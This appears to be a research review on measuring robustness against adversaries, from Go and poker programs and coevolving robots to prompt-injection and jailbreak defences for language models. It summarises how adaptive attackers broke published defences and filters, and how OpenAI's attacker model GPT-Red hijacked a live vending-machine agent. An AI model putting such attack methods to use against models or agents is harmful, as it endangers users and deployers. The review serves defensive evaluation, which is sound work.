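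Language models can show the same pattern in simple games. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had them play 50-round matches of a two-choice hide-and-seek game, in which the seeker wins a point by matching the hider's choice and loses one otherwise. After reinforcement learning, one model averaged +38.3 points as seeker and +33.4 as hider against an opponent that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. Against GPT-5.4, the same model averaged −8.6 and −17.5. The researchers had no matching results from before the training, so the training may not have made the model worse against GPT-5.4. But the model's high scores against the simple opponent were a poor guide to its performance against a more flexible one.

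*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how narrow specialists are. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. For each of 294 programs written by people, the researchers ran a separate search in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised programs to beat that one opponent. Of the 294 human programs, 283 (96.3%) were beaten or tied by at least one of the resulting specialists, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

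Programs the model wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average (excluding ties), so the specialists had learned something general. Still, most of a specialist's skill against its own target did not carry over to other opponents.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the search for many rounds, each time looking for a new program that could beat one or more earlier winners. When the only opponent was the latest winner, the programs often formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Programs became more general over the rounds in both cases, so replacing the opponent helped even when there was only one at a time. One program that the researchers chose as an example beat or tied about 85% of the human programs.

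### Good results that hide large weaknesses

For most interesting games, nobody can calculate the best reply to a strategy. Johanson and colleagues found a way to calculate it for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They could then compare each poker program's tournament results with its exploitability.

Losses were measured in milliblinds per game, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 milliblinds a game, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities, or worst-case losses, between 135 and 422, and the top-ranked program's was 300. The winner of a separate event, which rewarded winning the most from the other entrants, had an exploitability of 399. It was deliberately designed to do better against weak opponents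 in exchange for a larger worst-case loss.

Head-to-head results barely reflected these differences. The least exploitable program was less than half as exploitable as the top-ranked one, yet lost to it by about 3 milliblinds a game. These programs had competed against many opponents, so even testing against a panel may not reveal a large weakness. However, Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win the full exploitable amount without knowing a program's complete strategy in advance.

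The same study found a case of overfitting to a stand-in. The full game was too large to solve, so developers solved a simplified version and used the resulting strategy in the full game. With more computation, the strategy's exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Improving the stand-in by using a larger simplified game did lead to less exploitable strategies.

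Computers have solved Connect 4, so researchers can run a similar check by comparing each move with perfect play. In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave twelve language models five chances each to improve a deliberately weak Connect 4 program, with feedback on its performance. Five models raised the program's win rate against a reference engine that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Of these five programs, two also played perfect moves more often than before, two showed no change and one played them less often. Peng and Wang suggest that programs may have learned to exploit the engine's limited foresight. This is plausible, but each program's final test score rested on 50 games, so chance could explain some of the higher win rates.

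### Why a good defence against a known attacker proves little

The clearest evidence comes from Go, where researchers and developers went through several rounds of attack and defence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule to KataGo that blocked the adversary's strategy, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

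A second adversary, trained against the defended version of KataGo, won 95.7% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat this adversary. KataGo beats professionals, so amateurs, the adversary and KataGo form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions based on the second adversary's strategy. The adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo. After further training against versions of KataGo with this defense, the adversary won 47% of its games against that later version, even though KataGo was now searching far more deeply.

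*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end of 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this defensive training and never lost to the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 92% of games. The researchers also built a version of KataGo on a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness, and an updated adversary beat that version in 78% of games.

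They then tried nine rounds of training, in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker learned to beat the new defender. The final defender reliably beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a new attacker, which had not trained against earlier defenders, won 81% of its games against it.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the final defender searched eight times as much, the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of its games when the defender searched 128 times as much.

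Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on a single idea, which people can easily learn to counter. The defenders learned to stop each variation they met, but did not learn to counter the idea in general. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources compared with attacking. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

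This is a problem for evaluators who reuse an attacker. A developer can reach a very good score against a known attacker with fairly little effort, but testing whether that result holds against other attackers requires a new one, which may take much more effort to train.

### When gains against a strong opponent carry over

Chess players improve by practising against strong opponents, and the skills they gain usually help them against other people too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that many real games work this way. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the number of cycles among players of about the same strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, where differences in style matter most, and narrow again near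 the tip, where skill largely decides the result.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games, with roughly 1,000 computer players for each, and found the expected pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern in games between people on two online chess platforms. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in more than 10,000 games between people of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with cycles most common among players of middling strength.

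In a fully transitive game, facing one opponent at a time is enough for a player to keep improving, because anything that beats the opponent is stronger than it. For other games, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a player is guaranteed to improve if it learns to beat a group that covers all the relevant styles at some level of strength. This group is small at the highest levels of strength, so a very strong opponent should be a better reference than a mediocre one.

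Wang and colleagues present their Go results as evidence against this picture. KataGo is close to the tip, where there should be few cycles, yet it loses to a program that amateurs can beat. The difference in players helps reconcile the two findings. Most of the computer players in the 2020 study used general search methods, and the chess and Xiangqi players were people trying to beat whomever they met. Hardly any had trained only to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it trains against. So a game may be largely transitive among ordinary players and still have serious cycles once someone trains a player to beat a particular opponent.

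Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models with four published attack methods. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and their average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. For most targets, success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A target that resists a strong attacker should therefore usually resist weaker ones that use the same methods.

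These attackers are more like ordinary chess players than like the Go adversaries. They adjusted their prompts in response to the target's answers, but nobody had trained them to beat a particular target. The results suggest that ordinary attackers form a fairly stable ranking, but don't show how an attacker trained against one target would do.

How much an agent overfits to a single opponent also depends on the task. *PillagerBench* (2025) tests teams of AI agents in Minecraft competitions. In one experiment, an agent played 20 games in a row against a copy of itself and also met built-in opponents along the way. In a competition where the other team's strategy mattered a lot, the agent adapted to its copy and did worse against the built-in opponents. In another, where the other team had little effect on the agent's goals, practice made the agent more efficient and could improve its results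 against the built-in opponents too.

By analogy, a safety test should transfer best when the right behaviour doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy. Refusing a certain request no matter who makes it is easier than negotiating or detecting a bluff. But the model still has to recognise the request, and a new attacker may disguise it in a way the old one never tried.

A better score against one strong attacker is therefore most reassuring if the developer did not use that attacker for training or selection, and if the likely attackers are no more capable than it and rely on general methods. Casual users who try a few well-known tricks may fit this description, but a skilled attacker who can query a public model thousands of times and keep whatever works does not. Such an attacker is in much the same position as the Go adversaries, which could test as many positions as they liked on KataGo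 without seeing its weights.

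## What have experiments with coevolving opponents shown about measuring progress?

In the Go experiments, attackers and defenders took turns learning to beat each other. Researchers who evolve programs by imitating natural selection have used this arrangement, called *competitive coevolution*, since 1990. A program survives and is copied with small changes if it does well against the programs currently on the other side. Since both sides keep changing, the same score can reflect different levels of skill at different times.

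Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated robots as predators and prey. Predators evolved to catch prey quickly, and prey evolved to avoid capture for as long as possible. Over 150,000 generations, the predators' average score against the prey of their own time fell to about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey saved from generation 10,000, which showed that they had improved a lot. Their score against current prey fell because the prey had improved even more, so that score alone would wrongly suggest that the predators had got worse.

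This is called the *Red Queen effect*, a name the biologist Leigh Van Valen took in 1973 from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A flat score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same rate, and a rising score may mean that one side got better or that the other got worse.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

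Two sides can also adapt to each other forever without getting any better. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, who inherited their probabilities of choosing each move. When one population favoured rock, the other shifted towards paper, and the first then shifted towards scissors. In a typical run, the populations returned to their starting point after about 40 generations. Because of this *cycling*, later players had no lasting advantage over their ancestors, even though each generation adapted to its current opponents.

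*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability to beat opponents that earlier versions could beat. Every cycle involves some forgetting, but a population can forget without completing a cycle. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved block-shaped creatures that competed for control of a cube, and compared the champions of every tenth generation. In one run, only the first population's champions from generations 310 and 460 could beat the second population's champions from generations 410 to 430. The first population had therefore found a winning approach, lost it and found it again.

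*Disengagement* happens when one side wins so completely that the results carry no information. Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes a simple game that Watson and Pollack studied in 2001. Each player is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. When each player met 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one, the populations sometimes disengaged. If every player on one side loses every contest, selection can't favor the better ones. Safety tests have the same problem once scores reach the ceiling.

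Selection can even make players worse. In another version of the game, each player has several numbers, and the contest is decided by comparing the pair that is closest in value. This makes the game intransitive. A player with (2, 4) beats one with (1, 6) because the first numbers are closest and 2 is higher than 1, even though the winner's numbers add up to less. Noble reports that under this rule, selection for winning could push the players' numbers down.

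### Testing each version against saved opponents

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best player from each side in every generation. After the run, each saved player plays the saved opponents from its own generation and all earlier ones. They drew the results as a grid of shaded cells. With steady progress, the shading should change smoothly from older opponents to newer ones, while regular cycling should produce diagonal bands.

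Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 grids in published work. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular, tartan-like patchwork. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling, but Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can produce it too. A grid can therefore show that steady progress is missing without showing the cause.

In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano extended the method by adding opponents from later generations. The result is a *cross-play table*, which shows how every saved version of one side performs against every saved version of the other. The two invented examples below give the percentage of attacks that each defender resists. In both, attacker 1 and defender 1 are the oldest versions.

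Steady progress on both sides:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Defender 2 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Defender 3 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Defender 4 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

Cycling:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Defender 2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
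| Defender 3 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Defender 4 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

The scores a developer would see during training are on the diagonal, where each defender meets the attacker of its own time, and they are all 50% in both tables. Testing each new defender against the previous attacker doesn't help either, because the score is always 65% in the first table and 80% in the second, which makes the cycling defenders look better.

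The columns show the difference, because the attacker stays the same within each one. Against attacker 1, resistance climbs from 50% to 95% in the first table. In the second it rises to 80% and then falls to 20%, so defender 4 has lost the ability to resist an attacker that defender 2 handled well. The row averages also differ, rising from 27.5% to 72.5% in the first table and staying at 50% in the second.

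The upper right of the table contains each defender's results against later attackers. In the first table, resistance to attacker 4 rises from 5% to 35% over the first three defenders, although none of them faced it in training. This is some evidence of general improvement, but it is limited because attacker 4 descends from the attackers those defenders did face and may use similar methods.

A full table for 500 generations on each side requires 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon cut this to 2,500 by using only every tenth generation. Their smaller table can miss brief setbacks but still shows whether later versions keep beating older opponents.

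### Past champions and outside yardsticks

A natural response to forgetting is to make players keep practising against old opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, introduced the *hall of fame*, which saves good players from earlier generations so that new players compete against them as well as current opponents. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

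The drawback is that past champions become training material. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which predator and prey robots evolved with or without a hall of fame. The robots evolved with one were better at beating old opponents from their own run, but in some comparisons they lost to robots evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi attribute such results to overfitting to the saved opponents. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) reports another explanation from Nolfi and Floreano, that current opponents have less and less influence as the hall of fame grows.

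Researchers distinguish three kinds of progress. *Local progress* is improvement against current opponents, *historical progress* is improvement against past ones, and *global progress* is improvement against all possible ones. Training against a hall of fame of past opponents directly encourages historical progress, but global progress has to come from generalisation. Researchers need opponents from outside the run to measure global progress.

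In poker, whatever one player wins another loses, so the average winnings within a population are always zero, however well its members play. Noble and Watson therefore used fixed opponents to measure progress in Texas hold'em in 2001. According to Herrmann and Mittelbach's *Evolutionäre Algorithmen*, they evolved two populations of strategies, one with ordinary selection by chips won and the other with Pareto selection, which favours a strategy unless some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Every strategy then played 1,000 hands at each of two tables, where the opponents were five strategies that Noble and Watson had written by hand and never changed.

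The Pareto strategies did clearly better on average, but neither population made a profit at either table. This was a poor result, because the hand-written strategies were not especially strong, and it could not have been seen from the players' results against each other. A fixed benchmark like this is also limited, since ten strategies by the same two people can't represent every style of play, and a much stronger population might beat all of them.

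Miconi and Channon recommend testing the champions of one run against those of another, which is a less arbitrary way to choose opponents. The two sets of champions may be of similar strength because they come from the same process, but they have never played each other and so can't have adapted to each other. This lets them serve as a validation set for global progress, though they may still share weaknesses that come from the learning method or the rules of the game.

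### Does progress last?

According to Simione and Nolfi, earlier coevolution experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and populations most often cycled, repeatedly dropping and rediscovering similar strategies.

The researchers adapted the idea of a holdout for their own method. Each side had 80 robots. In each phase of 100 generations, ten robots from one side trained against ten opponents, with the other 70 held out. The researchers then ranked the 80 original robots and the ten newly trained ones by their results against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. A robot that had improved against its ten training opponents by getting worse against the rest was likely to be dropped.

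With this filter, predators showed global progress until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. Simione and Nolfi measured this by testing earlier generations against opponents from generation 150,000. In control runs, the robots trained against all 80 opponents and the researchers found no evidence of historical or global progress, so meeting more opponents in training was not enough to produce it. However, with only five runs of each method, the statistical tests could have missed a modest improvement in the control runs.

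*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods in ten runs each, with the same amount of computation per run. In the first, robots met ten past champions at a time, drawn at random from a hall of fame. The second removed weaker champions from the hall of fame, and the third filled a shared one from ten separate populations. The fourth, called the Generalist method, was a revised version of the filter. All four led to global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method did so without setbacks.

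The success of the ordinary hall of fame may not conflict with the 1998 results. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not include coevolution without an archive or filter, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the hall of fame beat it. They also used a newer learning algorithm than the one used in 1998.

They then tested the best predators from all four methods against the best prey from all four:

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
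|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive without weaker champions | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared hall of fame | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The difference between the two halls of fame suggests that variety matters, since the shared one drew its champions from ten populations instead of one. These averages still hide individual weaknesses. One predator from the Generalist method had made global progress on average but was still highly exploitable, because a prey that moved back and forth could make it spin harmlessly on the spot.

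Long-term progress is therefore possible, at least in this game. Both studies come from the same laboratory, use similar predator and prey robots, and favour a method that Nolfi helped to develop. Nolfi and Pagliuca say further research should check whether the results hold in other competitive settings.

### Recent experiments with changing opponents

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) used changing opponents to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. They trained it by having a judge model compare its answers with those of three other models. The system gave the trained model an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The system usually chose opponents with similar ratings, so the model met stronger ones as it improved. The opponents did not learn, so this isn't coevolution in the full sense.

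The results are mixed on the paper's claim that training against changing opponents is better than training against a single static one. After 500 training steps, the model trained against changing opponents won 51.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, up from 33.35% before training. A model trained only against Qwen2.5-32B had the same win rate. With an adjustment for answer length, the first model's win rate was 38.0%, compared with 35.8% for the best of the three models that each trained against one opponent from the pool.

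On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the model trained with changing opponents fell from 8.04 at step 300 to 7.82 at step 500, just below its score before training. Its main opponent at that stage was Qwen3-8B, which could not have changed, because it was not being trained and the researchers had stored its answers in advance. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the drop to Qwen3-8B weakening from 8.15 to 7.86. Those are the scores of another model, trained only against Qwen3-8B. Both models' scores therefore fell while they trained mainly or entirely against the same opponent. They may have had little left to learn from it, but differences of two or three tenths of a point could also be noise.

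A further test shows more clearly the danger of relying on one opponent. When the system almost always chose the opponent with the closest rating, the model ended up facing only Qwen3-8B. It finished with a rating of 2400, the highest of the three settings compared. Yet its win rate on AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark, dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% late in training. The rating was based on the training contests and did not reveal this decline.

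Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested what happens when only one side learns. In a small grid game, an attacker sends units towards four defenders. When both sides learned for 500 games, the attacker approached from both flanks in 94% of games, and the defenders spread out to cover different lanes in 93%. The attacker used the flanking tactic in 14% of games when it alone learned, and the defenders spread out in 13% when only they learned.

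Hill concludes that each side's development stalls once the other stops adapting. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because the side that did not learn chose its moves at random from the beginning. This made it weak as well as fixed, and the other side might have learned much more from a strong fixed opponent. An attacker that beats random defenders in 14 steps is under little pressure to develop better tactics, a situation close to disengagement.

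The survival times also illustrate the Red Queen effect. Defenders trained against the random attacker survived for 216 steps on average, while defenders that faced a learning attacker survived for 83. Because the random attacker was so weak, these averages don't show which group defends better. To find out, Hill would have to test both groups against the same attackers.

### Keeping the yardstick out of training

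All of these tools can measure one side's progress only by holding the other side fixed. Even in a cross-play table, where both sides evolved, the useful comparisons are between defenders facing the same attacker (down a column) or between attackers facing the same defender (along a row).

A fixed set of opponents becomes a less reliable measure of progress when players train against it. Herrmann and Mittelbach describe poker experiments from 1999 in which Barone and While trained one player against nine loose, aggressive opponents and another against nine tight, passive ones. The first learned to stay in with a strong hand when an opponent raised, because these opponents often raised with weak cards. The second learned to fold, because a raise from a tight player usually meant a strong hand. Each player did better at the type of table it had trained at. Noble and Watson's tables were more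 informative because the evolving strategies had not trained at them.

A good score against attackers used earlier in training gives a developer evidence of historical progress only. To get evidence of global progress, the developer has to test against attackers developed separately from that training.

Simione and Nolfi's filter used the 70 opponents held out of training to help decide which robots survived, which could have made those opponents less useful as a holdout. But the researchers chose a new training group in every phase, and the two sides swapped roles every 500 generations, so the opponents kept evolving too. A frozen set of attackers doesn't change, so it could become less effective as a filter with repeated use.

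## What happens to attack success rates when models are trained against known attackers?

The robots in these experiments met new opponents throughout their training. Developers defending language models have more often used a fixed list of past successful attacks. They train or adjust a defence, run the list again, and report how many attacks still work.

Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a prompt a user writes to get help that the model should refuse. A *prompt injection* is text meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should obey. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. In a *direct* injection, the text is in the user's message.

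### Defences that had reported success rates near zero

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting their methods to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were close to zero for most of these defences. The automated attackers proposed prompts, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better prompts. More than 500 people also tried to get past some of the defences in an online contest.

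| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
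| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a hidden task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |

Attack success rates had been very low in some earlier tests. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which tests an AI agent that uses tools such as a calendar or a bank account and finds planted instructions in what it reads. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's static attacks against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

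The closest cases are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, whose developers trained the model itself on examples of attacks in the hope that enough variety would also protect it against new ones. This training did little to stop attackers who could adapt.

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap between static and adaptive attack success rates. An adaptive attacker can retry after failing, so it would do better than a static attack even against a defence that nobody had tuned to known attacks. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and gave the attacker the detectors' confidence scores. They say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was to break.

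On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human red-teamers in 100%. The human figure counts a case as a success if any participant solved it, so a typical participant may well have done worse than the search. But a public model also faces many attackers, so the collective figure may better predict what will happen to it.

The same problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Slightly altered images can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and for years researchers soon broke defences published at leading conferences by using variants of simple, known attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed batch of altered images did not generalise. Developers got meaningful protection only when they searched for new attacks on the current model throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of alteration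 the search covered.

### Smaller gaps in 2026

Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, though the gap was often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded in up to 50% of cases.

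This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 cases, but they measured adaptive attacks, which take far more resources to run, on only 40 cases from a subset they describe as vulnerable. With so few cases, each one also shifts the adaptive success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, provide a fairer comparison, because they ran each attack with and without the defence. One of their targets was DeepSeek V4 Flash protected by Llama Guard 3, a model that filters harmful content. They used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks:

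| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of successes the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 68% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 98.0% | 97.9% | Almost none |

The last column accounts for adaptive attacks being stronger to begin with. The filter still protected much less against them, so the number of tries can't be the whole explanation.

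### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger attempt to keep generating new attacks during training, a method that had worked for image classifiers. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, here meaning that it learned alongside a varied group of defender models. Each simulated scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

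By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it on scenarios it had not trained on, using a copy of the arena from a public contest run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The contest's 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. In OpenAI's copy, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

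The 13% is far below the 100% that people achieved in the contest by Nasr and colleagues, but that contest had different targets and required only one success by any of several hundred people. OpenAI's comparison shows that GPT-Red was much stronger than these testers under these conditions, but it doesn't show the limit of what people can do.

GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a real system. It developed them on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

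OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Weaker precursors of GPT-Red had helped train every production model since GPT-5.3. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

### What OpenAI held out

OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success rates in environments held out of training, so the low rate is evidence that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise scenarios. However, GPT-Red had also written the training attacks. It adapts its attacks, but it is a fixed attacker because it had finished learning before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6.

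A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6, as researchers did with the Go adversaries, or to use an attacker that someone else developed.

The 84% and 0.05% success rates measure different things, so they don't show a fall from one to the other. GPT-Red found at least one successful indirect attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while 0.05% of individual direct attack attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. An attacker with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this only illustrates how much the unit matters.

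TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red also did better with indirect attacks, succeeding in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, about 75 times its rate with direct attacks.

### OpenAI's evidence that the improvement is real

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests with other sets of injections. On a set aimed at search and function-calling tools, the robustness score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set aimed at connectors, which link the model to outside services, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, the maximum, so that test can't measure further improvement. OpenAI describes these as known attacks, so the higher scores are weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

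An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Although OpenAI knew about this class of attack, training did not necessarily eliminate it.

A model can look more robust because it refuses more requests or has become less capable. OpenAI checked general capabilities and ran tests it had designed for unnecessary refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. It concludes that the model got better at resisting malicious instructions. The checks make a general loss of usefulness an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out that the model adapted to GPT-Red specifically. A model could learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's attacks without refusing more legitimate requests or losing other abilities.

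The improvement does not seem to extend to jailbreaks. In tests with multi-turn jailbreaks based on internal red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still revising that evaluation and calls the results directional. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, so the result reflects the training's limited scope more than a failure of the training.

### Tests of GPT-5.6 by others

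Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection for the model's release, using a benchmark called IPI (indirect prompt injection). According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models already had nearly the best possible scores.

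Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for OpenAI's models. The table compares them with the indirect success rates against GPT-Red that TechRepublic reports:

| Model | IPI: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | GPT-Red: share of indirect attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
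| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

GPT-Red could break GPT-5.5 but rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the attack success rate on IPI barely changed between the two models. The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also reverses between GPT-Red and IPI. Luna, the cheapest, looks slightly safer than Sol against GPT-Red but is more than twice as vulnerable on IPI. A developer who chose among the three by their GPT-Red results would have picked the one that did worst on IPI.

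This is the best evidence so far that much of GPT-5.6's gain is specific to the reference attacker, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and helped to build the benchmark. The comparison also covers only the last step of OpenAI's programme, because GPT-5.5 had already trained against GPT-Red's precursors. The benchmark can detect improvement, at least for Anthropic's own models, since the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

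A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on IPI, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, which suggests that Sol's failures are concentrated in certain scenarios or attacks.

*FORK* (Man, Shang et al., 2026) also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three agents its system was meant to protect. Without protection, Sol carried out the attacker's goal in 0.2% of cases on AgentDojo, where attacks are static, and 73.9% on FORK-World, where the attacker adapts and gets five attempts per scenario. However, the FORK-World attacker could rewrite the user's message before Sol saw it, and Sol had no access to the original. The 73.9% therefore reflects the attacker's powers more than Sol's resistance to ordinary prompt injection.

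### Training a guardrail against an attacker that keeps growing

OpenAI's published results don't show how GPT-5.6 would have turned out if it had been trained against a fixed set of attacks. Two smaller projects did make that comparison, using *guardrails*, separate models that check what a language model receives or does.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail to decide whether a prompt is safe. The attacker disguised harmful requests using a pool of strategies, which grew from 50 to 200 as the attacker collected new ones from public sources, combined existing ones and revised those that failed. The guardrail trained on both harmful and harmless requests in these disguises, so it couldn't succeed by rejecting everything that looked odd.

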